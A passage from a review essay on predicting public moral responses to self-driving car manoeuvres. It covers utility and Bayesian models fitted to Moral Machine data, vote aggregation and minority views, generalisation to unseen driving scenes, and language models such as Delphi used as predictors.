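where wᵢ is the list of weights for person i and w_g is the group's average. The table Σ_g records how much people differ on each feature and which weights tend to go together. The equation means that individuals are scattered around the group average in a bell curve.

Suppose the group's average weight for youth is 1, and people typically differ from it by 1. Someone's eight answers, taken alone, suggest a weight of 3, but with so few answers that estimate could easily be off by 2. The model averages the two figures, giving more influence to the more precise one, and gets 1.4. With more answers, the estimate would move towards 3. The model also uses the table Σ_g. If people who value infants highly also tend to value pregnant women highly, an answer about an infant helps to estimate both weights.

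Kim and colleagues ran the held-out test described earlier with groups of 4 to 128 people, comparing the hierarchical model with three simpler ones. The hierarchical model outperformed all three, and it improved as the groups grew. One of the simpler models did not improve with more people, because it estimated each person's weights separately, without using anyone else's answers. The paper shows the accuracies only in a graph, so they cannot be compared exactly with the 63.8 per cent.

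They also checked the model against response times, which they had not used to fit it. Among 1,727 American visitors, people took longer to answer dilemmas for which the model gave each choice a probability near 0.5. This is modest evidence that the probabilities reflect how hard a dilemma feels.

A car that needs only the average response could use w_g and ignore the individual weights. Those weights become useful if the designer wants to know how many people would object to a manoeuvre and how strongly.

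### A vote among 1.3 million models

Noothigattu and colleagues also fitted a utility model to each person, but used only that person's answers. Their model had 23 features, and the average voter had made about 14 comparisons. With fewer answers than features, many different sets of weights usually fit a voter's answers perfectly, and there is no way to tell from the answers which set is right. In a simulation with only 10 features, where the true preferences were known, the learned models and the true preferences gave the same winner among five options in 84.3 per cent of cases after 30 comparisons per voter, and in 92.4 per cent after 100. The researchers accept that 14 comparisons may be too few for accurate individual models, but expect much of the error to cancel out across voters.

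A car in an emergency has no time to run 1.3 million models, so the system averages their weights in advance into a single summary model. When the car faces a dilemma, the system scores each option with the average weights and chooses the one with the highest score. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that this option would win or tie for first place in an election under any voting rule that treats all options alike and never makes an option lose because it moved up in someone's ranking. Almost all familiar voting rules meet these conditions.

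The proof covers elections among voters drawn from the summary model, who share one set of weights and differ only by random noise. Real voters can also have different weights. Suppose 60 per cent of people favour option A by 2 points and 40 per cent favour option B by 4. On average, people favour B by 0.4 points, so the summary model picks B, although A would win a vote.

Noothigattu and colleagues compared the summary model's choice with the winner of a simulated election among the individual models in 3,000 test dilemmas. The two matched in 98.2 per cent of dilemmas with two options and 95.1 per cent of those with ten. Averaging the weights therefore loses little, but the comparison was between models, so it does not measure how often the system predicts what people choose. The researchers could not test that for the whole electorate, because nobody knows how 1.3 million people would have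 voted on a new dilemma.

The best evidence that models of individual people can be accurate comes from a project on distributing donated food in Pittsburgh, cited by Noothigattu and colleagues. A few dozen people who knew the work well each answered up to 100 comparisons, and the resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90 per cent accuracy. Few drivers or pedestrians would answer 100 questions about passing distances, but a paid panel might.

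Under some voting rules, removing a losing option can change the winner. Noothigattu and colleagues also proved that this cannot happen with their kind of model under two common rules, the Borda count (which awards points by rank) and the Copeland rule (which counts head-to-head wins). A car using the system, whose list of candidate actions may keep changing, would therefore not switch from one manoeuvre to another merely because a third, worse one had dropped off the list.

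### What a neural network found

All these models assume that the effects of features add up. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, tested that assumption with a neural network, which can combine features in any way the data support. They looked for dilemmas where the network predicted decisions better than a utility model did. Their data were 12.5 million Moral Machine decisions in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. They trained each model on 80 per cent of the decisions, and the table gives its accuracy on the rest.

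| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All characters count equally | 57.1% |
| One weight for people, another for animals | 63.0% |
| A separate weight for each character | 73.2% |
| The same, plus penalties for swerving and illegal crossing | 76.3% |
| Neural network | 77.4% |

The network leads the best utility model by only 1.1 percentage points on average, but the utility model makes some very large errors on individual dilemmas. In one, a pregnant woman was crossing illegally and a cat legally, and the car had to swerve to spare the woman. People spared her 77.9 per cent of the time. The network predicted 79.7 per cent and the utility model 41.1 per cent. The utility model had learned a penalty for illegal crossing and another for swerving, and together they outweighed the difference in value between a woman and a cat. Most people evidently disregard the traffic light when the alternative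 is to kill a human to save a pet.

The utility model also mispredicted choices involving age. When the choice was between a man and a boy, 11.3 per cent of people spared the man. The utility model predicted 41.7 per cent and the network 9.7 per cent. Agrawal and colleagues concluded that people recognise certain kinds of dilemma, such as human against animal or old against young, and then give less weight to the other details. They added six features to the utility model, one for each kind of contrast that the website generated. Accuracy rose to 77.1 per cent, almost level with the network, and the model was still easy to interpret. They found further exceptions in the remaining errors. For example, people were much less keen to save humans over animals when all the humans were criminals.

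The utility models did very well with samples the size of a large laboratory study, and the network overtook them only when it had about 100,000 decisions or more. A company that commissions a survey of a few thousand answers about cyclists and lane markings should therefore probably start with a utility model, but it should expect to miss exceptions of the kind the network found. For example, people may object strongly to crossing a solid line when a bend hides the oncoming lane and hardly at all when the road is visibly empty. A model with one fixed penalty for crossing the line would be wrong in both cases, and these errors might barely lower its overall accuracy.

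The six added features also have a weakness. People may already think in these categories, or they may have started to only after noticing that the website's questions were about age. Situations in ordinary traffic are not arranged around such contrasts, so features that help on the website may not help on the road.

Neural networks also have an advantage when people's moral weights don't follow the bell curve that the Bayesian model assumes. Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger (2020), in *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning*, simulated six populations of 3,000 people with the same average moral weights and the same amount of variation. The weights followed a bell curve in one population and a different skewed distribution in each of the other five. The network outperformed the hierarchical Bayesian model on the skewed populations, even though the researchers had given the Bayesian model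 the exact group average and variation. Like Kim and colleagues, they report accuracies in graphs.

The simulated people chose according to the utility formula that Kim and colleagues had assumed, so the study cannot show whether real people do. It does show that two populations with identical averages can behave differently enough to favour different models. The network learned how the group behaves but nothing about individuals, and giving it eight answers from each person made no significant difference to its accuracy.

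### Models of emotion

A predictor could output an emotion, such as anger, instead of a choice. Two recent models connect driving with emotion, but neither produces quite what a car would need.

In *Towards human-compatible autonomous car*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2023) had 69 passengers ride in the back of a car on public roads in Guangzhou, with a black curtain hiding the front seats. Either a person or software from WeRide, a Chinese self-driving company, drove each of three stretches. Passengers rated six emotions, including enjoyment, fear and tension, before the study and again after each stretch. They also said whether they thought the driver was human. They recognised the software more often than chance, but did no better than chance when a person was driving.

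Li and colleagues' model uses changes in a passenger's emotions to predict whether the passenger will judge the driver to be human. A language model converts the passenger's ratings and any written comments into lists of numbers, and the distance between the lists from before and after measures how far the passenger's feelings have moved. Passengers whose feelings had moved further were more likely to judge the driver human. Li and colleagues checked the model against these judgments, which have no moral content. The distance also doesn't show how the feelings changed, so a passenger who has become happier and one who has become frightened can get the same value. The study did record feelings minutes after a real ride, which is rare in this field, although a third of the passengers were WeRide employees.

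Dong and colleagues also used emotions as inputs, but they predicted a moral judgment. In their experiment on sacrificing pedestrians, participants who felt more gratitude and less contempt were less likely to lower their rating of the decision-maker after learning the outcome. A designer could use such a relationship to turn ten emotions into one number, but would still need a model to predict the emotions.

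Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion in an active inference model of human driving*, do have emotion as an output. Active inference is a theory in which an agent chooses actions that should bring about the outcomes it prefers and reduce its uncertainty. The researchers used an existing model of this type, in which a simulated driver predicts what other vehicles will do, and derived two quantities from it. Valence, meaning how good or bad the driver feels, is the value of the present situation and its expected future minus the value that the driver had been expecting a moment before. Arousal, meaning how alert the driver is, depends on the predicted probability p of a collision and is proportional to

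−(p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p))

This is zero when a collision is either impossible or certain, and greatest when p is one half.

Schumann and colleagues ran 128 simulations in each of two situations, one with an oncoming car that might veer across the road and one with a car that might ignore a give-way sign. When the other driver broke the rules, the simulated driver's valence fell and arousal rose, a combination psychologists label anger. After a successful escape, the simulated driver became relaxed. Just before an unavoidable crash, arousal dropped because the outcome was no longer uncertain, and valence rose slightly because the crash would be slower than the driver had feared. They admit that the fall in arousal is probably unrealistic and suggest that real people would still be uncertain about how badly they would be hurt.

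Schumann and colleagues have not compared the model's output with human data. They say only that the pattern of anger at rule-breaking agrees with earlier studies of drivers. A self-driving car could run such a model for the cyclist or the oncoming driver to estimate how they would feel about each candidate action. But valence in this model measures disappointed expectations. The model would predict that a cyclist who expects every car to pass too closely would feel little when the next one did, so training a car to avoid negative valence would not teach it to leave more room. Schumann and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that their simulated driver would soon stop minding a traffic jam.

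### What an average hides

A model usually produces one number for a whole population, whatever response it predicts. Suppose people rate two manoeuvres for a car behind a cyclist, waiting and passing closely, on a scale from −10 to +10. Everyone finds waiting mildly annoying and rates it −1. The 80 per cent who mostly drive rate the close pass +1, while the 20 per cent who cycle rate it −5.

| Rule | Waiting | Close pass | Car's choice |
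|---|---|---|---|
| Highest mean rating | −1 | −0.2 | Close pass |
| Preference of the majority | 20% | 80% | Close pass |
| Best rating from the worst-off group | −1 | −5 | Waiting |

The close pass wins under both the mean and majority rule, although a fifth of the population strongly condemns it. If the cyclists rated it below −9, its mean rating would fall below −1, and a car using the mean would wait. Under majority rule, the strength of their objection makes no difference.

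Like majority rule, a utility model trained on choices does not measure how strongly people object. If 80 per cent of people choose the close pass, the fitted model gives it a lead of about 1.39, whether the other 20 per cent found the decision difficult or were appalled. The lead would also be 1.39 if each person, when asked repeatedly, chose the close pass four times out of five. Researchers need ratings, or several answers from each person, to tell these cases apart.

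Choosing the option with the best rating from the worst-off group protects the cyclists but is hard to apply to individuals. One respondent in a thousand who misread the scale could veto a manoeuvre that everyone else approved, and somebody will object to any manoeuvre, including waiting. A more practical version might use the average rating among the least satisfied tenth of respondents, or exclude actions that more than a set share of people condemn. Both require predicting the spread of ratings as well as the mean. Both also require ratings to be comparable between people, as does averaging across all respondents, since one person's −5 may be another's −2.

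In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer and colleagues criticise the voting-based system for averaging weights. They consider a population split into a majority and a minority, with everyone in each group holding the same views. They find that when the groups disagree, the minority gets its way in a smaller share of cases than its share of the population, and that this shortfall grows as the groups' views diverge.

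A little geometry shows why. Treat each group's list of weights as an arrow, with both arrows the same length and an angle θ between them. Averaging produces a new arrow between the two, closer to the majority's. If the minority makes up a share α of the population, the angle φ between the majority's arrow and the new one satisfies

tan φ = α sin θ / (1 − α + α cos θ)

If disputes are spread evenly over all possible combinations of features, the minority wins a share φ/θ of them. The more often a minority disagrees with the majority, the less influence it has relative to its size. A minority of 20 per cent wins 18 per cent of disputes when the groups disagree about a third of all cases, 16 per cent when they disagree about half, and 6 per cent when they disagree about five-sixths.

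A simple majority vote would be even harsher on the minority, which would lose every dispute. Letting a randomly chosen respondent decide each case would give the minority exactly its 20 per cent share, but two identical scenes could end differently, which passengers and courts might find hard to accept.

Noothigattu and colleagues defend voting because they see no alternative. Philosophers have debated the right principles for centuries without agreeing, so a car that must act can at best follow an approximation of them that society accepts. They quote Conitzer and colleagues, who argue that combining many people's views may be morally better than relying on any one person, because individual mistakes cancel out. They add that as lawmakers or ethicists agree on principles, engineers could build these in, and voting would settle only what was left.

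The argument about mistakes holds for random errors, such as a visitor clicking the wrong picture, but not for the cyclists' objection to the close pass. The whole group shares that objection and it is not a mistake, yet averaging still dilutes it. The fallback argument is stronger, because a firm rule on minimum passing distance would protect cyclists however the vote went, though it works only where such a rule exists.

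Noothigattu and colleagues suggest replacing the single summary model with a small number of models, each representing a different body of opinion. Gros and colleagues propose looking for subgroups whose members agree more with one another. Either approach would let a designer see that drivers and cyclists disagree before combining their views. Noothigattu and colleagues point out that their proof about voting rules would no longer apply. The choice of voting rule would then affect what the car does, and the designers would have to defend that choice.

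## Whether fitted models hold in new driving scenarios

A voting rule combines survey respondents' views on the dilemmas they were shown. On the road, a car would constantly encounter scenes that no respondent had judged and people no researcher had surveyed. Published accuracy figures are weak evidence of how well a response predictor would do in those conditions.

### Five meanings of "unseen"

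The table lists five ways a scene or answer can be new to a model trained on Dutch students' ratings of cars overtaking cyclists. They are ordered roughly from easiest to hardest.

| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| The respondent | Another Dutch student rates a scene from the training data |
| The combination of known features | The training data contain wide passes on straight roads and close passes near bends, and the model must predict the response to a wide pass near a bend |
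| A feature | An ambulance is approaching, and no training scene contained one |
| The kind of situation | The car is merging onto a motorway |
| The population | Lorry drivers in Texas rate the overtaking scenes |

The order is only rough. Texan lorry drivers might largely agree with Dutch students about overtaking, while a single new feature could reverse everyone's opinion.

Researchers usually choose the held-out answers at random, so the training and test sets have nearly the same mix of features, situations and people. If a few hundred answers involve an ambulance, some will land in each set, and if the survey has no ambulances, neither set will have any. Such a test can reveal errors in a model's predictions for new respondents and new combinations of features, but not for features, situations or populations missing from the survey.

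*Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) used this kind of split on 15.2 million Moral Machine decisions about pedestrians. Some dilemmas had over 2,500 answers, so roughly 2,000 went into the training data and 500 into the test, and the model only had to predict more answers to dilemmas it had trained on. Rarer dilemmas appeared only in the test, as combinations the model had not seen. The reported accuracy averages over both kinds, so it doesn't show how much harder the new combinations were. Each visitor answered 13 dilemmas, and the split could put some of those answers in the training data and others in the test, so the test respondents were not all new either.

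Kim and colleagues tested new combinations more directly, since a visitor's last five dilemmas almost always differed from the first eight. But the people and the 18 features were the same. Gros and colleagues had 30 scenarios built from six attributes and one group of respondents, so they could have tested at most the first two rows of the table, however they divided their data. Noothigattu and colleagues did not test their voting system against any new human answers.

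### How the models go wrong

Suppose the car is behind the cyclist again, and the road is clear except for an oncoming ambulance with its siren on. The car could complete a wide pass safely, but the ambulance driver would have to brake. People who approve of the wide pass on an empty road would probably condemn it here. If the two scenes differ only in the ambulance, a utility model with no ambulance feature would give the pass the same score in both, because all of its features would have the same values.

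In the cyclist scene, the invented scores gave totals of 1.10 for crossing the line and 0.95 for waiting. If the ambulance lowers the true average response to crossing from 0.80 to 0.30, the correct total for crossing is 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.85, and the car should wait. The model still outputs 0.80, so the car crosses. A measure of the model's confidence would not reveal the error, because the model's inputs match those of a familiar scene.

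The designers might add an ambulance feature to the list without collecting any answers about ambulances. The feature would be zero in every training scene, so the data would contain no information about its weight. Kim and colleagues' Bayesian model starts with an estimate of zero for each group weight and a range of uncertainty around it, which the answers narrow. The estimate for the ambulance weight would stay at zero, but its range would stay wide, so the designers could at least see that no data supported the estimate.

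An additive model can also fail when every feature is familiar. Agrawal and colleagues compared a dilemma between a girl and an old woman with one in which an adult woman accompanied each of them. An additive model must make the same prediction for both dilemmas, because the two adult women cancel out. Visitors treated the dilemmas alike when the girl's side was crossing legally, but when it was crossing illegally, they penalised it more if the girl had an adult with her. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse a child who crosses illegally because she may not know better, but do not excuse an adult.

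Agrawal and colleagues checked this with new, paid participants. Three of the four differences they expected were statistically significant, and seven of the eight comparisons in which they expected no difference showed none. A researcher who finds such an exception can add a feature for it to the model. But the Moral Machine data allow more than 11,000 three-way combinations of features, and Agrawal and colleagues found the important ones by studying the model's errors across millions of answers. Researchers can't do this for a new kind of scene, because no one has answered questions about it yet.

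A neural network can learn combinations that nobody has listed, but little constrains its output outside its training data. Training adjusts the weights on each input in proportion to that input's value. If the ambulance input is always zero in training, these adjustments are zero too, and its weights keep their random starting values. Two networks with different random starts could therefore give the same outputs for every training scene but different outputs for the first scene with an ambulance. Some training methods shrink unused weights towards zero, so the ambulance would have no effect on the network's output, as in the utility model.

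### Judgments of everyday driving

To test whether a model fitted to fatal dilemmas also predicts people's judgments of ordinary traffic, researchers need to collect those judgments. Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues (2025) collected some for *Morality on the road*, the first traffic experiment on the Agent-Deed-Consequences model. According to this model, people judge an action by the person's character and intentions, whether the deed follows the rules, and its consequences.

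The 274 participants, all with at least a master's degree in philosophy, each read two short stories about human drivers. In one, a caring or abusive parent is late taking a child to school. The parent either stops at a yellow light or speeds up to beat the red, and the child either arrives on time or misses school after a minor accident. In the other, a man who is either kind or resentful towards a stray dog drives his disabled mother's cat to the vet. He either obeys the traffic rules or ignores a stop sign, and he either delivers the cat safely or causes an accident. Each story had eight versions, covering every combination of these details, and each participant read one version of each story. They rated from 1 to 10 how acceptable the driver's action was, personally and for society, and Pflanzer and colleagues averaged the two ratings.

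In the school story, character explained about 15 per cent of the variation in ratings, the deed 12 per cent and the consequence 4 per cent. The published averages for character and deed show that their effects did not simply add up.

| | Breaks the rule | Obeys the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bad character | 2.87 | 4.67 |
| Good character | 4.59 | 7.77 |

An additive model fitted to three of these cells would predict 4.67 + 4.59 − 2.87 = 6.39 for the fourth, in which a good driver obeys the rule. The actual average was 1.4 points higher. The model would make this error on a new combination of known features, in an everyday scene with only three features.

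The cat story is more relevant to self-driving cars because it applied the same three components to a different situation. The statistical model explained about 49 per cent of the variation in ratings of the school story but only 8 per cent for the cat story. With 23 parameters and about 270 ratings, the model would have explained about 8 per cent of the variation even if the ratings had been random. Weights learned from the school story would therefore have predicted large differences between versions of the cat story, but the analysis found no reliable ones.

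That result is odd because in some versions the man ignores a stop sign and causes an accident. Pflanzer and colleagues suspect that the story failed to convey the three components, and they repeated their analysis without it. Dropping the story is reasonable in a study of how people judge, but a self-driving car has to act even in scenes where its model fits badly.

Weights from the Moral Machine could not predict differences in ratings among the eight versions of the school story, because none of the website's nine factors varies among them. The fatal dilemmas mostly vary the consequence, which had the smallest effect in the school story, though the consequences there, a minor accident and a missed day of school, were small.

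Gros and colleagues' model would do somewhat better, because it has weights for physical harm and for the vehicle's own traffic violations. It has no weight for the driver's character. An automated car has no character in the ordinary sense, but the reason for its journey, such as taking an injured passenger to hospital, might affect people's moral judgments in a similar way.

Pflanzer and colleagues also sorted the participants by whether they cared most about character, duties or consequences, and found no significant difference in how the three groups weighed the components. In NC State's *A New Test to Help Driverless Cars Make 'Moral' Decisions?*, the study's co-author Veljko Dubljević concludes from this that "we can generalize the findings". The evidence for that is thin. Only 37 participants fell into the duty group, fewer than five for each version of a story, so the study could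 easily have missed a real difference. Even perfect agreement among the groups would only be evidence that the findings extend to new respondents. The cat story suggests they don't extend to new situations. Dubljević names testing in broader populations and several languages as the next step.

Interviews give some idea of what else a model for everyday driving would need. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, showed 18 experts on automated vehicles a video much like the cyclist example. The car approaches a cyclist riding at half its speed, double yellow lines forbid crossing, and the opposite lane is empty for now. The passenger will be late for an important meeting if the car slows down.

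Suryana and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and identified 13 categories of reasons. The experts consistently put safety first, were flexible about road markings, and weighed efficiency, comfort and public acceptance against one another. The Moral Machine has no features for efficiency, comfort or public acceptance, and Gros and colleagues left delay out of their survey. The expert interviews could not measure how much the public cares about each reason. A survey would have to vary the reasons systematically before anyone could fit weights to them.

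### Outcomes that are only possible

Pflanzer and colleagues told participants how each drive ended, and the deaths in the Moral Machine are also certain, but a car has to choose before it knows the outcome. Pflanzer and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the outcome may have affected participants' ratings, because people tend to judge a driver as more reckless when the same risky decision happens to end badly, which philosophers call moral luck. In Dong and colleagues' cliff experiment, knowing the outcome lowered one rating by more than a point out of five.

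To use weights learned from certain deaths, a designer has to assume how people's disapproval changes with probability. Suppose a model gives a death a weight of −10 and a short delay behind the cyclist a weight of −0.5, and crossing the line carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal collision. If disapproval is proportional to the probability p, the penalty for crossing is

−10 × 0.0001 = −0.001

and the car crosses. But people might object to taking any noticeable risk with someone's life merely to save time. Their disapproval could then follow

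−2 − 8p

whenever p is above zero. Crossing now has a penalty of about −2, and the car waits. Both formulas give −10 for a certain death, and both models assign nothing when there is no risk. Answers about certain outcomes would fit either one equally well, however many millions of them a website collected.

A survey could avoid moral luck by stopping each scene when the car has to choose and asking for a rating then. It could vary the chance of a collision to find out which formula better matches the ratings. Respondents may not understand a figure like 1 in 10,000, so the survey would also have to check whether they rate a scene differently when they see the gap and the oncoming car than when they read the odds.

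### Other countries and other road users

Awad and colleagues provide the largest body of evidence on how responses vary between populations. They calculated the nine average effects for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, then grouped countries with similar results, which produced three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries, the Eastern one includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one consists of Latin American countries, France and some territories linked to France.

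The preferences for sparing the young and people of higher status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. The Southern cluster also had a much weaker preference for sparing humans over pets, and stronger preferences for sparing women and fit people. The preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for sparing people crossing legally were about equally strong in all three clusters. The same clusters appeared when Awad and colleagues analysed only visitors who had relied on the pictures, so they were not an effect of translation.

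These clusters make the differences between countries look more clear-cut than they are. Before grouping the countries, Awad and colleagues rescaled each effect by how much it varied between countries, so factors on which countries barely differ counted as much as those on which they differ a lot. The smallest samples also give imprecise estimates. If 101 visitors each complete one session, they answer 202 dilemmas about age, and the estimated effect can easily be off by 0.1 in either direction. Some of the differences may also come from who found the website in each country.

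An average model will often correctly predict the majority's choice in a country it has no data from. For example, people in nearly all countries preferred to spare women over men, though by different margins. Errors become more likely when two preferences conflict. Suppose being young has a weight of 1.5 in one country and 0.6 in another, and crossing legally has a weight of 1.0 in both. If a young person is crossing illegally and an old person legally, most people in the first country would spare the young person and most in the second would spare the old one. A model fitted in the first country would therefore be wrong in the second when age and legality conflicted, although it would be right when only one of them differed.

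A country's culture and economy could help designers roughly estimate the weights for a country that hasn't been surveyed, but they would still need local answers. Awad and colleagues found that people in individualistic cultures had a stronger preference for sparing the larger group. People in poorer countries and those with weaker institutions were more tolerant of illegal crossing, and people in countries with greater economic inequality favoured those of high status more. However, the correlation between a country's cultural distance from the United States and the distance between the two countries' Moral Machine preferences was 0.49, which accounts for only about a quarter of the variation.

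Among Gros and colleagues' Dutch participants, 36 per cent mainly cycled and only 8 per cent mainly used a car, so the weights fitted to their answers might not hold for a Dutch town where most people drive. However, Awad and colleagues found that age, gender, income, education, politics and religion made little difference to the nine effects and never reversed one. They did not report results by how people travel, which may matter more than those traits when the question is how much room to give a cyclist.

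### Whether a few principles could carry over

There is a serious argument that models could do better in new scenes than all this suggests. In *How should autonomous vehicles behave in moral dilemmas?*, Powell, Cheng and Waldmann (2016) compared people's judgments of how to program self-driving cars with their judgments of human drivers. They argue that these judgments reflect abstract moral principles. If people judge a new scene by asking who is in danger, who caused the danger and who has right of way, then a model doesn't need a separate weight for ambulances. It could treat an ambulance as a vehicle with right of way, carrying someone in danger.

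Kim and colleagues built their model on a similar theory, in which people learn general moral concepts from those around them and apply them to particular cases. They converted the website's characters into abstract features, so that a female doctor, for example, counts as female and as a doctor. A model with one weight per abstract feature predicted held-out answers better than a model with one weight per character. This result gives the theory some support, but the abstract model also had fewer weights to estimate. With samples of 4 to 128 people, having fewer weights can by itself improve accuracy, whether or not people think in abstract terms.

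The researchers also assigned abstract features to each character by hand, and left learning these assignments from data to future work. New scenes may be difficult because somebody has to make these assignments, such as deciding whether an ambulance without its siren on still counts as carrying someone in danger, or whether a delivery robot on a crossing counts as a pedestrian.

The Moral Machine data contain one clear case of a principle failing to carry over. Most people spare humans over animals, so a model that had learned this principle from data without criminals would predict that people also spare a criminal over a dog. When Agrawal and colleagues tested this with new participants, people saved criminals 11 to 28 per cent less often than they saved an ordinary man, an old man or a homeless man in the same position. Another principle, about what people deserve, may explain the exception,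 but a model could use it to predict this result only if it already included that principle.

Existing data could help decide between the two views. Researchers could remove every dilemma with a girl in it, fit both kinds of model to the rest, and predict the answers to the removed dilemmas. The character model would have no weight for a girl, while the abstract model could combine the weights for female and young. Repeating this for each character would show how often the abstract model gets close to the accuracy it would have had if fitted with the removed data.

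Researchers could run a harder test by fitting an abstract model to ratings of fatal dilemmas and using it to predict ratings of overtaking, merging and yielding. They would need to publish in advance which abstract features each everyday scene has, because otherwise they could choose the features that made the predictions correct. If the model then did nearly as well as one trained on everyday ratings, that would be strong evidence for a small set of shared principles. If it did no better than always predicting the average rating, designers would have to survey every kind of situation in which they wanted to use a predictor.

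### A sound test

To test whether a model is fit for use on the road, researchers should leave out whole kinds of situation, one at a time, for example by training it on overtaking, merging and junctions and testing it on zebra crossings. They should also leave out countries, and combinations of country and situation, because a model might handle a new situation in a familiar country and a familiar situation in a new country, but fail when both are new. The number of situation types matters more than the number of answers. A survey with 100,000 answers about five kinds of situation gives only five measurements of how well the model handles a new kind.

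The researchers also need to finalize the list of features before they look at the situations they have left out. Agrawal and colleagues' method of adding features to correct a model's largest errors is a good way to learn about the Moral Machine, but using it on the zebra crossings would mean they no longer tested the model on a new kind of situation.

A fitted model's accuracy means little unless it is compared with that of simple alternatives. One alternative predicts the average training rating for every action. Another is a rule with two or three features, such as whether the manoeuvre is legal and how much room it leaves. The comparison should also include the ordinary driving score J, because if J ranks the manoeuvres as people do, the car gains nothing by consulting a response predictor.

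Agrawal and colleagues report a noise ceiling of 80.4 per cent, compared with 76.8 per cent for their neural network. They calculated the ceiling by predicting people's answers to each dilemma from those same answers, and they note that this was not a held-out test. This method sets the ceiling too high when each dilemma has few answers. If people are evenly split on a dilemma and five of them answer it, the majority answer will match about 69 per cent of those five answers on average, although nobody could predict a sixth person's answer better than half the time. Taking the majority answer from half of the respondents and scoring it on the other half removes this error, though it may set the ceiling slightly too low.

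The test should also report calibration, the match between the model's stated probabilities and how often people respond that way. People should make about 80 per cent of the choices to which the model gives a probability near 0.8. Calibration can fail in a new situation even when the model ranks the actions correctly. Suppose a utility model gives an action a probability of 0.88 because its utility is 2 higher than the alternative's. If people answer less consistently about merging than about crashes, so that the same difference has half its usual effect, the true probability is 0.73. A designer who rules out any action that more than a fifth of people reject would allow this one, because the model predicts that 12 per cent will reject it when 27 per cent actually do.

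The researchers should report results for the group that the model predicts worst. Awad and colleagues' country samples ranged from 101 to 448,125 people, so a few countries with large samples can dominate any overall figure. If 80 per cent of the answers come from countries where a model is right 90 per cent of the time, and the rest from countries where it is right 60 per cent of the time, its overall accuracy is still 84 per cent.

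The models by Kim, Agrawal, Gros and their colleagues have not passed a test of this kind. Xu and colleagues' driving benchmark keeps some cities for testing only, but its ratings measure competent driving. Two recent evaluations of language models use moral dilemmas, but the dilemmas vary too little to provide such a test. One dataset in *SimBench* (2025) averages 17,720 responses per question but has only three questions, and its published example concerns a runaway railway car. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 10,000 generated scenarios, all built from the Moral Machine's nine factors. It scores each language model by how far its nine average effects are from the human ones, so a model could get a perfect score and still be wrong about the ambulance.

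## Language models as predictors of moral response

A utility model cannot account for an ambulance unless it has a feature for one. A language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, takes any text as input instead of a fixed list of features. A designer could describe the cyclist, the solid line and the oncoming ambulance in three sentences, ask the model how people would rate a wide pass, and get a predicted rating without surveying anyone about ambulances.

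Developers train a language model to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text. Much of that text contains moral judgments, in novels, news reports, advice columns and arguments about other people's driving, so a model has to learn a good deal about what people approve of to predict it well. Most developers then train the model further on human ratings of its answers.

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, describe how researchers use such a model in place of survey participants. The prompt names a group of people, describes a situation and asks the survey question. To get one number for a car, a designer could read off the probability p(k) that the model gives to each rating k on a scale from 1 to 10 and take the average:

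f(s, a) = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + ... + 10 × p(10)

In an encouraging early study from 2023, Dillion and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios and people's ratings, as Schröder and colleagues recount. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship.

### What to ask the model

The wording of a moral question can greatly change a language model's answer. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) describes an experiment that presented six language models with cases in which someone witnesses a crime by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The researchers asked whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and whether the model itself would. When asked what is right or what they themselves would do, the models favoured reporting in over 90 per cent of cases on average. When asked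 what people do, they predicted reporting in around half of cases, and less often the closer the culprit was to the witness.

A response predictor needs to estimate how people would judge an action. For a car passing close to a cyclist, the average response is the average rating that cyclists and drivers would give the pass in a survey. The pass may be wrong, and many drivers do it anyway, but neither fact is the average response. A designer who asks the model whether the pass is right may get a rule from the highway code, and one who asks what drivers do may get a description of bad habits.

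As a small check against human answers, four annotators judged 80 of the experiment's cases. The models' predictions of behaviour ranked the cases in nearly the same order as the annotators did, with a rank correlation above 0.90, but the average error was 0.227 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model can therefore rank cases well and still be far off in estimating how many people take each side. The annotators judged whether each crime should be reported, so their answers are a poor standard for predictions of what people do.

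The designer must also specify in the prompt whose judgment they want. But naming a group, such as lorry drivers in Texas, doesn't guarantee an answer that matches theirs. Schröder and colleagues cite several studies in which language models failed to reproduce the variety of human answers, or the differences between cultures, even when the prompts described different people.

### Delphi

In October 2021, the Allen Institute for AI, a research organisation in Seattle, put a model called Delphi online. Visitors typed in a situation and received a short verdict such as "it's rude". In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) describe how they built Delphi by further training Unicorn, a language model built to answer common-sense questions, on 1.7 million moral judgments by paid online workers. The later journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through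 the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), describes these workers as mainly educated, white and American.

Delphi gave the same judgment as the workers for 92.8 per cent of held-out situations. GPT-3, a general language model of the time, matched them for 60.2 per cent, and GPT-4 later reached 79.5 per cent. Part of that gap comes from exposure to the task, since GPT-3 rose to 82.8 per cent when its prompt included worked examples. The held-out situations also came from the same collections as the training data, so most were new combinations of familiar material.

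Two other results matter more for self-driving cars. With only 0.1 per cent of the training examples, fewer than 2,000, Delphi reached 86.9 per cent accuracy. Most of the necessary knowledge was evidently already in the language model, which is the main reason to hope that such models can predict responses to scenes no survey has covered. Jiang and colleagues also compared training on bare actions, such as "speaking", with training on a mixture that included detailed ones, such as "speaking loudly in a library". The mixture gave higher accuracy (89.7 against 87.1 per cent) with only a seventh as many examples. A company that pays for ratings of traffic scenes should probably buy fewer ratings and describe each scene in more detail.

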